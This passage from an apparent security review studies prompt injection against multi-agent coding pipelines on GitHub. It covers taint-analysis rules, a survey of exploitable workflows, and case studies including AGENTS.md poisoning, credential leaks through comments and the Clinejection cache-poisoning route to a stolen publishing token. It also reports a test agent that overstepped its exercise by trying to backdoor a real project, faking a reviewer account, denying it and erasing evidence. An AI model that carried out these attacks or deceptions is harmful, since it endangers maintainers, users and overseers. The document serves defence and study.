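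The route a message takes seems to matter mainly when agents reword it. When the final wording was fixed, none of the 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, which the researchers defined as a difference of at least 10 points with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. When relays could rewrite the message, 10 of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, but no effect appeared in more than two models. Under one signing policy, switching from one route to another reduced how often GPT-5.4 acted on false claims by 33.3 points and how often Claude did by 16.7, but increased the rate for Llama by 6.7 points and left Nemotron's unchanged. The routes differed in several ways at once, so these results are weak evidence about whether longer chains are more dangerous.

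**The signer threshold limited valid proofs, but not what the models requested.** In a study with usable results from Claude and Nemotron, Nemotron requested the action on 40% to 50% of false claims when the attacker controlled no signers. Claude made no requests on false claims when the attacker controlled too few signers. Once the attacker controlled enough, Claude requested the action on 40.0% of false claims under a rule requiring one particular signer, 33.3% under a rule requiring two particular signers, and 3.3% under a two-of-three rule. However, Claude also acted on just 0.8% of true claims under the two-of-three rule, so a more demanding policy may have stopped legitimate work as well.

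In a separate test of the threshold, no false claim below the cut led to an action, and every false claim at the cut did. These results came only from Llama, on 80 tasks. Claude and Nemotron produced output in the right format in the pilot but failed checks on their behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could exclude models merely for being cautious. Llama also acted on 98.3% of unsigned false claims in the identity study, so its results below the cut don't show how it behaves elsewhere.

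Zhu and colleagues also tried to test all three graphs together, but excluded the results because relaying agents produced badly formatted messages that the original checks missed. The paper therefore has no experiment that follows a message from delivery through authorisation to action while all three graphs vary. The tasks were synthetic, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents make these mistakes. The case for putting the check in the tool is stronger than the case for any particular percentage, because it requires only that one model sometimes makes requests it shouldn't.

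### What a valid signature leaves open

Authentication doesn't stop an injected request. If the triage agent copies a stranger's extra build step from issue 412 into task 17, its software signs the task file, and the coding agent's software follows its rules correctly by accepting it.

Showing the signature to the model might make an attack more likely to succeed. In the 24-task study, Claude and Nemotron acted on false claims more often when the claims came with signed authority, so a model may also be more likely to act on an injected request when a credible agent has signed it and passed it on.

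Injection also undermines the authority cut when agents are among the signers. The cut assumes that honest signers don't sign unsupported claims, but an agent that reads public text may do so without anyone stealing its key. An analyst can allow for this by combining the cut with the writer calculation. Let R be the signers whose input the public can reach. In the worst case, the number of keys an attacker must steal is

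min { |Q \ R| : Q ∈ 𝒬ₓ }

where Q \ R means the members of Q that are not in R. For the two-of-three rule with M₁, M₂ and the triage agent, R contains the triage agent, so the smallest remainder is 1. A rule that looked as if it required two stolen keys might need only one, plus a well-written issue. If the third member were the coding agent and the rule accepted any two of the three agents, the answer would be 0. Like W(c), this count can overestimate an outsider's influence, but it gives the maintainers a good reason not to count two agents that read the same issue as independent approvals.

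A signed statement can be wrong even when no outsider has interfered, as when the coding agent skips a test and reports that all the tests passed. The maintainers can later use the signature to see which agent made the statement, but it doesn't help the release agent decide whether to believe it. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authentication of the source, authorisation for the specific action and an independent check of the facts, although they haven't tested the combination. Test results are easy to check independently, because the release agent's software can run the tests itself or read the results directly from the test service. There is no equally simple way to check whether a library that a stranger recommends is safe to install.

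## How often outsiders can reach agents through GitHub workflows

An attacker can inject the extra build step in issue 412 without a stolen key if a workflow passes an outsider's text to a model. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such workflows among 13,392 public ones that use AI-related components, from 10,792 repositories. They judged that an outsider could exploit 496 of the workflows, or 3.7%. They assumed the outsider can open issues, comment and propose changes, but can't edit workflow files, settings or secrets.

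### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script

To call a model, workflow authors usually add an action (a packaged step published for reuse) and fill in a prompt rather than write their own code. Some actions run a full agent with tools, while others send the prompt to a model and return its answer as text.

An outsider can exploit either kind. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, the outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent with tools, and the harm happens while the agent is running. The triage agent might read issue 412 and run a command it finds there. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the text influences the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. The model may have no tools, but its answer works as a handoff message, which the script treats as trusted because it came from an earlier step in the same workflow.

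Script injection, an older attack on workflows, requires text that the shell will run as a command. A prompt-to-script attack can succeed with an ordinary English sentence, because the script may work exactly as its author intended but act on a wrong answer from the model.

### The codex issue labeller

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository called openai/codex. A workflow there labels new issues, and Wang and colleagues found both patterns in it. In their simplified version, it works like this:

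1. Somebody opens an issue, which starts the workflow.
2. The first job puts the issue's title and body into a prompt, next to the maintainers' instruction to choose labels and return them in a structured format.
3. The job gives the prompt to codex-action, which runs the Codex agent. The setting `allow-users: "*"` lets anyone start it.
4. The agent's last message becomes an output called `final-message`, which the job passes on under the name `labels`.
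5. A second job extracts each label and applies it to the issue with GitHub's command-line tool.

The prompt-to-agent path ends at step 3, where the stranger's text reaches an agent that can run commands within whatever sandbox the action provides. The prompt-to-script path continues to step 5, where the risk is much smaller because the second job takes the issue number from GitHub's own event data. A stranger who controls the agent's answer can therefore mislabel only their own issue, which matters mainly if people or other workflows treat one of the labels as approval. OpenAI acknowledged the finding.

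Other prompt-to-script cases are worse. Google's example workflow for run-gemini-cli, an action that runs its Gemini agent, let the model return the labels and the issue number. The workflow checked the labels but not the number, so one malicious issue could change the labels on another issue or a pull request. An older GitHub template, `summary.yml`, pasted a model's summary of the issue straight into a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early, and the shell would then treat the rest as commands. A count of prompt-to-script cases therefore includes both wrong labels and commands that run under the workflow's token. Google and GitHub have since changed these files.

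### The taint rules

Wang and colleagues found these paths with TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them. It turns each workflow into a graph whose edges show where data may flow from one value or step to another. In the rules below, τ(v) = ⊤ means the value v is tainted, and u ⇝ v means data can flow from u to v. For one use of an action A, Prompt(A) is the prompt inputs and Output(A) is the model-written outputs.

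1. Text that an outsider can write starts out tainted: u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤.
2. Taint follows the data: τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤.
3. If τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and A runs an agent with tools, the path is prompt-to-agent.
4. If τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A), then τ(v) = ⊤.
5. If τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w is a sensitive operation in a later step, the path is prompt-to-script.

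In the codex workflow, rule 1 taints the issue's title and body, rule 2 carries the taint into the prompt, and rule 3 reports the first path. For the second path, rule 4 taints `final-message`, rule 2 carries the taint through `labels` to the second job, and rule 5 reports the path at the command that applies the labels.

Most of the survey's results depend on rule 4, which assumes that a tainted prompt taints every output of that model call. Ordinary taint analysis follows text as programs copy, join or cut it. Without rule 4 it would stop at the prompt, because a model that reads a long bug report and answers "bug" hasn't copied anything. The writer calculation similarly assumes that an agent passes on the influence of everyone whose text it reads. Rule 4 overestimates influence in the same way, because it treats a choice between two labels and a page of free text as equally tainted.

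After finding a path, TaintAWI looks for a guard that blocks outsiders from using it. A guard may be a list of permitted users in the action's settings, or a workflow condition that checks the sender, the author_association field or a trusted label. A setting that allows everyone doesn't count as a guard. A prompt instruction to ignore injected instructions doesn't count either, because the same model processes that line and the attack together.

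Most of these guards restrict only who can start the agent. An attacker then has to wait for someone with permission to start it on the attacker's issue, but can still write indirectly to whatever the agent produces.

### The results

| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Use at least one AI-related action | 13,392 |
| Have a path from outsider text to an agent or a script | 881 |
| Have a path, but with an effective guard | 362 |
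| Reported by TaintAWI | 519 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 496 |

The figure of 881 is better for judging whose text reaches a model, and 496 is better for judging what an outsider can do without a maintainer's help.

Of the 362 guarded workflows, 306 relied only on a check built into the action, 27 only on a condition in the workflow file, and 29 on both. So only 56 of the 881 workflow authors had added an effective check of their own. Built-in checks are also rare. Of the 1,033 AI-related actions Wang and colleagues examined, 21 let the workflow's author restrict who may call them. A language model extracted these details from each action's files, and two of the researchers agreed with 95.9% of its entries in a sample of 100 actions. The count of 21 is low partly because 301 of the actions don't use a language model, but even if all 21 were among the other 732, they would make up less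 than 3% of them.

The confirmed cases began with ordinary contributions: an issue's title or body in 429 cases, a pull request's title or body in 50, a comment or review in 24, and a branch name or commit message in 18. Some cases had more than one starting point. GitHub's December 2026 block on pull_request_target therefore leaves most of these paths open.

The review confirmed 496 cases, of which 419 were prompt-to-script and 103 were prompt-to-agent, with 26 counted as both. In 391 cases, the outsider could affect an operation that changes something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment. In 307, the outsider could affect a shell command or another tool, and in 81, a file. Only four cases involved sending data to an outside address, although a public comment can also leak a secret.

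### Why tools that stop at the prompt missed most cases

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's OpenGrep rules look for risky patterns in the workflow file. ARGUS and CodeQL trace the flow of data, and the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompts to watch.

| Tool | Alerts | Confirmed cases found, of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
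| OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 |

All the cases these four tools found were prompt-to-agent. None of the tools had anything like rule 4, so they couldn't connect an issue to a script that acts on the model's answer. With rule 4 turned off, TaintAWI's own total fell from 496 to 103.

That experiment is better evidence for the rule than the comparison with other tools, because all 496 cases in the comparison came from TaintAWI's own alerts, so it found every one by definition. To estimate what TaintAWI had missed, Wang and colleagues checked 100 alerts from each of the four other tools that TaintAWI had not raised, and found 13 real cases among the 400. If the same rate held across all of the about 5,700 such alerts, TaintAWI missed around 185 cases, or fewer if several tools flagged the same workflow. This estimate leaves out any case that all five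 tools missed.

### One action behind 393 cases

GitHub's ai-inference action accounts for 393 of the 496 cases. It sends a prompt to a model and returns text, and Wang and colleagues class it as a plain model call, not an agent. Under rule 3, such an action can't produce a prompt-to-agent case, so all 393 must be purely prompt-to-script. The 103 prompt-to-agent cases must then be the 103 that used other actions.

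A copied template explains part of this concentration. Of the 519 workflows that TaintAWI reported, 93 reused the older `summary.yml`. If the review confirmed all 93, they would make up about a quarter of the 393 confirmed workflows. The true share may be higher, because people edit templates after copying them. But many workflows had separate designs. Maintainers accepted, fixed or acknowledged 26 of the reported cases, and 19 of those used ai-inference. Seven of the 19 files were called `summary.yml`, and the others included spam filters, pull request checks and a program that writes commit messages.

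The lack of a caller check probably matters more. The cloud security company Wiz reviewed the main actions, and Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found that only claude-code-action and codex-action check the caller themselves. By default, both require write access. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives very different rates:

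| Action | Checks the caller by default | Workflows in the sample | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

These actions differ in how people use them as well as in their default check, since people use ai-inference largely for jobs that read issues from strangers. The method may also make claude-code-action look safer than it is. Wiz found that the actions it reviewed insert issue and comment text into prompts themselves, and an analyser that reads only the workflow file could miss that text. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the finding that few workflow authors add a check when the action doesn't supply one.

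Most of these 393 workflows may no longer run. GitHub (2025) described ai-inference as a template for calling GitHub Models, a service that let workflows send prompts to a model using the token they already had. GitHub shut that service down for all customers on 30 July 2026, about three months after the survey (GitHub, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, learned of the shutdown on 9 August when a workflow in one of his repositories failed.

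A workflow that relied on GitHub Models no longer has a model for an outsider to influence, unless its owner has switched to another provider. Without the ai-inference cases, the survey's count falls to 103, less than 1% of the sample. In four-fifths of the original cases, the danger was that a script trusted the answer of a model without tools, but in all of the remaining 103, a stranger's text reaches an agent with tools. Some maintainers may also have made their workflows riskier by replacing them. GitHub suggests Copilot for building AI workflows on its platform, and anyone who gave their old prompt to an agent with tools would have let strangers keep influencing the workflow and given them more power over it.

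### What the manual review can establish

Wang and colleagues confirmed the 496 cases by reading the workflow files. Attacking other people's repositories would have been wrong, but without such tests, "exploitable" means only that a path for an attack exists. An attack could still fail because the model ignores the injected text, the workflow fails for an unrelated reason, or the project never set up the secret that the attacker hopes to steal. The 95.6% precision they report (496 of 519) is the share of their own tool's findings that they confirmed on review.

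Many of the workflows may also have been inactive. The community had already reported 153 of the 496, which left 343 new ones. The researchers prioritized 187 of these because the repository had at least one star or the workflow had run successfully at least once. The other 156 met neither condition. Of the 187, 102 had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability, and the researchers formally reported the remaining 85. Maintainers responded to 26 reports and accepted or fixed 24, which supports the review in those cases. However, maintainers may fix a plausible weakness without testing it, and the other 59 reports went unanswered for unknown reasons.

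In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) instead ran real workflows in temporary repositories, so GitHub's sandboxes, credentials and permission limits all applied. This gives much better evidence about each workflow, but they tested only eleven attack scenarios on five workflows. Neither approach can show what fraction of the 496 would fail in practice.

The sample is also limited to public repositories that are not forks. Wang and colleagues found workflows by searching for the names of AI actions, so they would have missed those that start an agent only with a typed command. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows using claude-code-action, over twice as many as in the survey. Growth or different search methods could explain the difference. The denominator of the 3.7% figure is also imprecise, because the search included actions that turned out not to use a language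 model.

The survey's most important limit for a pipeline of several agents is that it examines workflows largely one at a time. TaintAWI follows data between the steps and jobs of a workflow, and into a reusable workflow that it calls. Its published rules don't connect two separate workflows when one posts a comment and the other reads it. They also start from text that the workflow file itself handles, so they show no path when the file gives an agent only an issue number and the agent opens the issue with its own tool. The stranger's words still reach the model in that case. In the example pipeline, TaintAWI could show that a stranger reaches the triage agent, but someone would have to trace by hand the route through the task folder to the publishing token.

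### Later counts, and how often anyone tries

A parallel survey suggests that 496 is a poor guide to the total across GitHub. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 112,568 workflows from repositories active in the year to March 2026 and identified 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, more than eight times as many. That is also 3.7% of the sample, but the match is a coincidence because the sample wasn't limited to workflows that use AI actions. This survey also predates the end of GitHub Models.

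Attempted attacks are far rarer than workflows open to them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for hidden text aimed at AI agents. It found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. Of these, 39 were in issues, which agrees with the survey about where outsiders get in. But 19 of the attacks targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies, while at least 156 of the survey's cases were in repositories with no stars, so an exposed workflow in an obscure repository may go unnoticed for years.

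Two of the 43 attacks targeted the codex issue labeller. On 3 and 4 April 2026, someone opened issues with hidden instructions to run commands that would expose details of the agent's environment. Both issues were still online in November. Nakibly and Babo later tested all 43 attacks on five models acting as the targeted agents, using tools that recorded each model's calls without running them. Four models followed none of the attacks. The smallest, gpt-5.6-luna, followed eight fully or partly, including both codex attacks. This test doesn't show what happened in the real workflow in April, which had its own model and safeguards.

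The census also counts only text that GitHub hides from human readers, such as comments in a page's source code. It would not count an extra build step that a stranger writes openly among the instructions for reproducing a crash, as in issue 412.

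## Reported incidents and demonstrated attacks

Case reports trace an outsider's text from one agent to the next, though only for a few systems. The workflow survey only counted paths, and the search for hidden text only counted attempts. Researchers staged three of the attacks in the table to show that they were possible. In the Cline case, somebody published an unauthorised version of a real package. In the UK test, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a project unrelated to the test.

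| Case | Writer and channel | Reader and its authority | Assumption that failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow | A stranger in an issue, then an agent in a shared workspace | A labelling agent with a GitHub token | Only the checked answer passes between the two agents | Demonstration |
| Comment and Control | A stranger in a pull request, issue or comment | Three vendors' agents, with API keys and tokens | Protections around the agent keep its credentials in | Demonstration |
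| GitLost | A stranger in a public issue | An agent that could read private repositories | An agent with private access can safely reply in public | Demonstration |
| Clinejection | A stranger in an issue title | A triage agent with a command line and access to a build cache | An agent without publishing rights can't affect a release | Unauthorised package, though the entry point is only probable |
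| UK AI Security Institute test | An AI agent using several accounts | A maintainer who could merge code | The agent would keep to the exercise | Real attempt, which the maintainer refused |

### OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow

OpenAI used a workflow in its own repository to find issues that repeated earlier ones. Elad Meged of Novee Security presented an attack on it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The workflow ran Codex twice within one job:

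1. Somebody opened an issue, and the job made a working copy of the repository.
2. A classifying agent read the issue. It had no GitHub token, and its prompt told it to be strict.
3. An ordinary script checked the agent's classification.
4. A labelling agent, which did hold a token, started in the same working copy and applied the label.

The designers evidently expected strangers to try to manipulate the classifying agent. They gave it no credentials and put a check outside the model, between it and the agent that had credentials. The check is close to a certified script in Clark and Wilson's scheme. A stranger who took control of the classifying agent could only get a wrong classification through the check.

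But the two agents also shared the working copy, which the script didn't check. Developers use a file called AGENTS.md to leave standing instructions for coding agents, and Codex loads it at the start of every run. The classifying agent could write to this file, so a malicious issue could lead it to save instructions there while returning a normal classification. The script would approve the classification, and the labelling agent would load the attacker's instructions as if OpenAI's developers had written them. It could then do anything its token permitted, not just apply a label.

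The check worked correctly, but it covered only one of two channels. A map of this pipeline that showed only the classification passing between the agents would have made the design look sound. Adding the working copy would have revealed the problem, especially if AGENTS.md had its own entry. The labelling agent might treat most files in the repository as material to work on, but it treated AGENTS.md as instructions, so anyone who could write to that file could direct the agent.

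Automated analysis could easily miss this route too. The taint rules that Wang and colleagues published follow the outputs a workflow passes between steps, which don't include files an agent leaves behind.

OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, so the labelling agent starts without anything the classifying agent saved. It also made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects from changes. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI also documented the file as an untrusted input. The separate copies are the most convincing part of the fix because they work even if the classifying agent follows every instruction in the issue. The documentation helps only developers who read it, and Novee warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious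 GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

### The other Novee demonstrations

Meged chose companies that make coding agents so that nobody could blame the flaws on an inexperienced customer. His other targets were Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, again in the vendors' own repositories. Both attacks began with text in an issue, which the agents read while running in automated workflows. Nobody is present in such workflows to approve each action, so the agents' software had to determine in advance which actions were safe.

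In Anthropic's case, the software checked commands for signs of danger, but Meged found a harmful one that passed and could let the agent expose the workflow's credentials. Meged got around Anthropic's first two fixes before a third closed the flaw, and the exchange took about three months. During that time, Anthropic said that a remaining weakness, which let the agent read files outside its workspace, was outside its threat model. The next attack used that weakness. Underhill reports that Anthropic eventually assigned the problem an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

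Google's workflow kept its credentials in a different process from the one that ran the agent's commands. The designers assumed that the agent couldn't reach the credentials there, but it could, because both processes ran on the same machine. Google gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and changed Gemini CLI's rules for what to trust when no person is present.

These were demonstrations, and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed them. They still matter when comparing who can write to an agent's input with what the agent has authority to do, because an analyst who relies on the agent's settings may write "read-only" or "no access to secrets" when the software doesn't fully enforce either.

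### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed attacks on three agents that run in GitHub workflows: Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. They called the pattern Comment and Control, a name it shares with the survey by Fendley and colleagues. Attackers usually need their own server to send orders to a hijacked machine and collect what it steals, but here GitHub served both purposes. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the attacker's text arrived in a pull request title, an issue or a comment, and how the agent published credentials in a comment or a commit.

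In the attack on Copilot, the attacker put instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display to human readers. Somebody with permission then assigned the issue to Copilot without seeing those instructions, and Copilot read them along with the visible text. A check on who started the agent would have passed, because that person was entitled to start it.

GitHub had protected Copilot with a filter for sensitive settings, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. Guan got past all three and exposed four credentials. Techzine reports that GitHub first called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid a $500 reward.

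### GitLost

The attack that the security company Noma calls *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) needed no stolen credentials. An agent built on GitHub's Agentic Workflows handled issues in a public repository, and it could also read the organisation's private repositories and post comments. Levi opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

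In the workflow Levi tested, an attacker needs only to open an issue and wait, as Levi says, but the organisation must first have given an agent on a public repository access to private ones. He describes the attacker as unauthenticated, although opening an issue requires a GitHub account. Projects that use GitHub's integrity filter with its default settings may be better protected than the demonstration suggests.

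The writer calculation would show that the public could influence this agent, but not that the public could see private files. For that, the analyst has to follow the arrows in the other direction. Let V(c) be everyone who could end up seeing the contents of channel c:

V(c) = the direct readers of c ∪ ⋃ { V(w) : some agent reads c and can write to w }

The analyst can work this out in passes, as with W(c). The private repository's direct readers were members of the organisation, but the agent could read it and write to a public issue, so V included everyone. The danger arises when an outsider belongs both to W for the agent's input and to V for something private that the agent can read. The triage agent in the example pipeline would create this danger if it could open private security reports, because it reads public issues and can comment on them.

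### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what followed. The workflow's settings let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent by opening an issue and gave the agent command-line access. The workflow also inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt.

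The agent's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code, and the workflow held no publishing credentials. However, a workflow on a repository's default branch can also write to the build cache, even if its author didn't intend it to. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published test versions of the software, took files from the same cache.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan, explained in *Clinejection* how an outsider could use this connection:

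1. The outsider opens an issue with instructions in the title.
2. The triage agent follows them and runs a program that the outsider has supplied.
3. The program replaces files in the build cache.
4. The nightly release workflow restores the files and runs them.
5. The outsider's code, now inside the release workflow, copies the publishing tokens.

Only the triage agent had to misread anything. The release workflow used no language model and ran the files it found, as it did every night. The writer calculation would have revealed this connection if the diagram had included the cache, because a script that runs whatever it reads passes on influence at least as well as an agent does. Without the cache, the triage and release workflows would have looked unconnected.

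Tokens from the nightly workflow could also publish ordinary releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied tokens to the publisher, and npm, the registry for its command-line tool, tied them to the package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for nightly and ordinary releases. Cline later told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for ordinary releases had reduced the exposure. But that approval was part of the release process, and someone with a stolen token could publish without going through it.

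#### From the report to the unauthorised package

Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tried again by email and direct message, then published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the triage workflow and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on an npm page that listed no active tokens for the organisation, but that page didn't include the exposed token.

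The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. But one token still worked, and on 17 February somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

Cline CLI 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous version, plus a script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, on the user's computer. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, counted about 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected is unclear because automated builds also download packages.

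Accounts of the harm differ. Rizwan writes that no malicious code reached any user, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the package as malicious, while GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity. Installing an agent on people's computers without asking them seems harmful when the agent can run commands there, even if nobody then misused it. An attacker with that token could still have done far more harm.

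#### What the evidence supports about the entry point

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, but the available evidence is less definite. Khan tested the triage agent on a copy of Cline's repository, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran his program in every attempt. He did not attack Cline's real release process, and inferred the rest of the attack route from the workflow files and his earlier work on caches.

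Khan also found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had made public. This suggests that somebody had got into the cache before he published his article. He writes that the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but that it is unclear whether the intruder used it. If the thief got the token this way, they must have taken it before 17 February, because Cline had removed the triage workflow by then. The eight days between disclosure and publication therefore don't measure how quickly an outsider turned Khan's article into an attack.

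Somebody certainly obtained a publishing token and used it. They probably began by manipulating an AI agent, but nobody has published the issue they would have used to do so.

Cline abandoned AI triage and stopped using caches in any workflow with publishing credentials. It also replaced the long-lived npm tokens with short-lived credentials and began attaching a signed record to each version that identifies the workflow run and source code behind it. This would have exposed version 2.3.0, which didn't come from a workflow run. A signed record might not expose a package altered during a nightly run that had loaded poisoned files, because the run and source code it named would both be genuine, but removing the cache addresses that case.

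Rizwan concludes that giving an agent a command line while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is a good rule for estimating the worst case. If the maintainers had applied it to the triage agent in December 2025, they would have asked what any program on that machine could reach, which included the cache.

### One agent behind several accounts

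The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it challenged agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. It gave them open internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The report lists 19 such actions, most as part of one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5.

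During a test exercise, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and wrongly connected it to two software developers. It then tried to add malicious code to a project that one of them maintained, hoping that a machine inside the exercise would install the update. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. The agent opened a pull request containing both the malicious code and a working bug fix. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the person who publicly warned the maintainer as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent denied the accusation and rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence.

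The agent also posted from another account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The original account then thanked this user for the independent verification. To readers of the thread, the agent's two accounts would have looked like a contributor and a satisfied reviewer.

GitHub recorded the accounts correctly, and they had the same permissions as any stranger. The deception relied on how many people seemed to agree, which permissions don't measure. This matters for any pipeline where someone counts accounts. If the example project's triage agent gave higher priority to bugs that several users confirmed, one attacker with three accounts could supply the confirmations.

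Several agents also used the same account. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, separately broke into an account another agent had created. A GitHub account name therefore didn't identify which agent had written a message, and a public website became a channel between runs that AISI had intended to be independent.

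The agent also tried to reach other AI systems by hiding instructions in an issue. It addressed the instructions to any coding assistant that might triage the issue, and named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. An agent can therefore attack an issue tracker without anyone asking it to.

The maintainer closed the pull request, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The project's defence held because a person had read the code and the maintainer listened. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had wrongly assumed they wouldn't use it against outsiders. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary.

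The conditions limit what the results show about ordinary use. Mythos 5 isn't available to the public with these safeguards off, and in some runs an error in the task led the agent to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. But AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, too many to dismiss as a fluke.

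#### The October replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools for their October 2026 report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from that, so the summary is in effect a handoff message from an agent to itself. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

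After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section that explicitly ruled out the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit section clearly helped, but it still failed in 12% of trials, which is too often for a reliable boundary. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators would usually put such a rule in the system or user prompt, where a model might give it more weight. Still, teams shouldn't assume that the next agent will follow a warning in a handoff just because it can repeat the warning correctly.

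Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would cause real harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often.

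Mythos 5 also misread the maintainer's CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. It often took the file as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a person who uses a coding assistant would have the same file.

### How much case reports can establish

A single successful demonstration proves that an attack path exists in the tested system. Guan's demonstration showed that GitHub's three protections could fail, and a demonstration against OpenAI's script showed that it didn't control everything passing between its agents. Maintainers with the same arrangement have good reason to change it without waiting for statistics.

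Such demonstrations can't show how common the attack path is or how often an attack would succeed. Levi found a wording that worked after repeated tries, but doesn't say how many failed. Khan reports that every attempt succeeded, but doesn't say how many he made. Neither had reason to choose a typical project. Meged wanted prominent vendors, which makes his results more striking but less representative. The survey of GitHub workflows is better evidence of how common the path is.

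Most published cases also come from companies that sell security products. Novee and Noma are security vendors, and Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, recommends its own scanners in its article on Cline. These companies have a commercial reason to find dramatic flaws and describe them in strong terms. That is a reason to trust the attack paths they describe more than words such as "critical" or "millions", though the findings can still be true, and fixes to the affected products support several of them. Cline had a reason to play down its own incident. AISI, the Johns Hopkins researchers and Khan don't have these commercial ties, although Khan publishes a tool for the kind of attack he described.

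Published reports are also incomplete. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator, the three companies in Comment and Control paid rewards but issued no public advisories or CVE entries. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it had rated 9.4 out of 10. People running older versions may not have learned of the problem, and a search of CVE entries would not have found these attacks.

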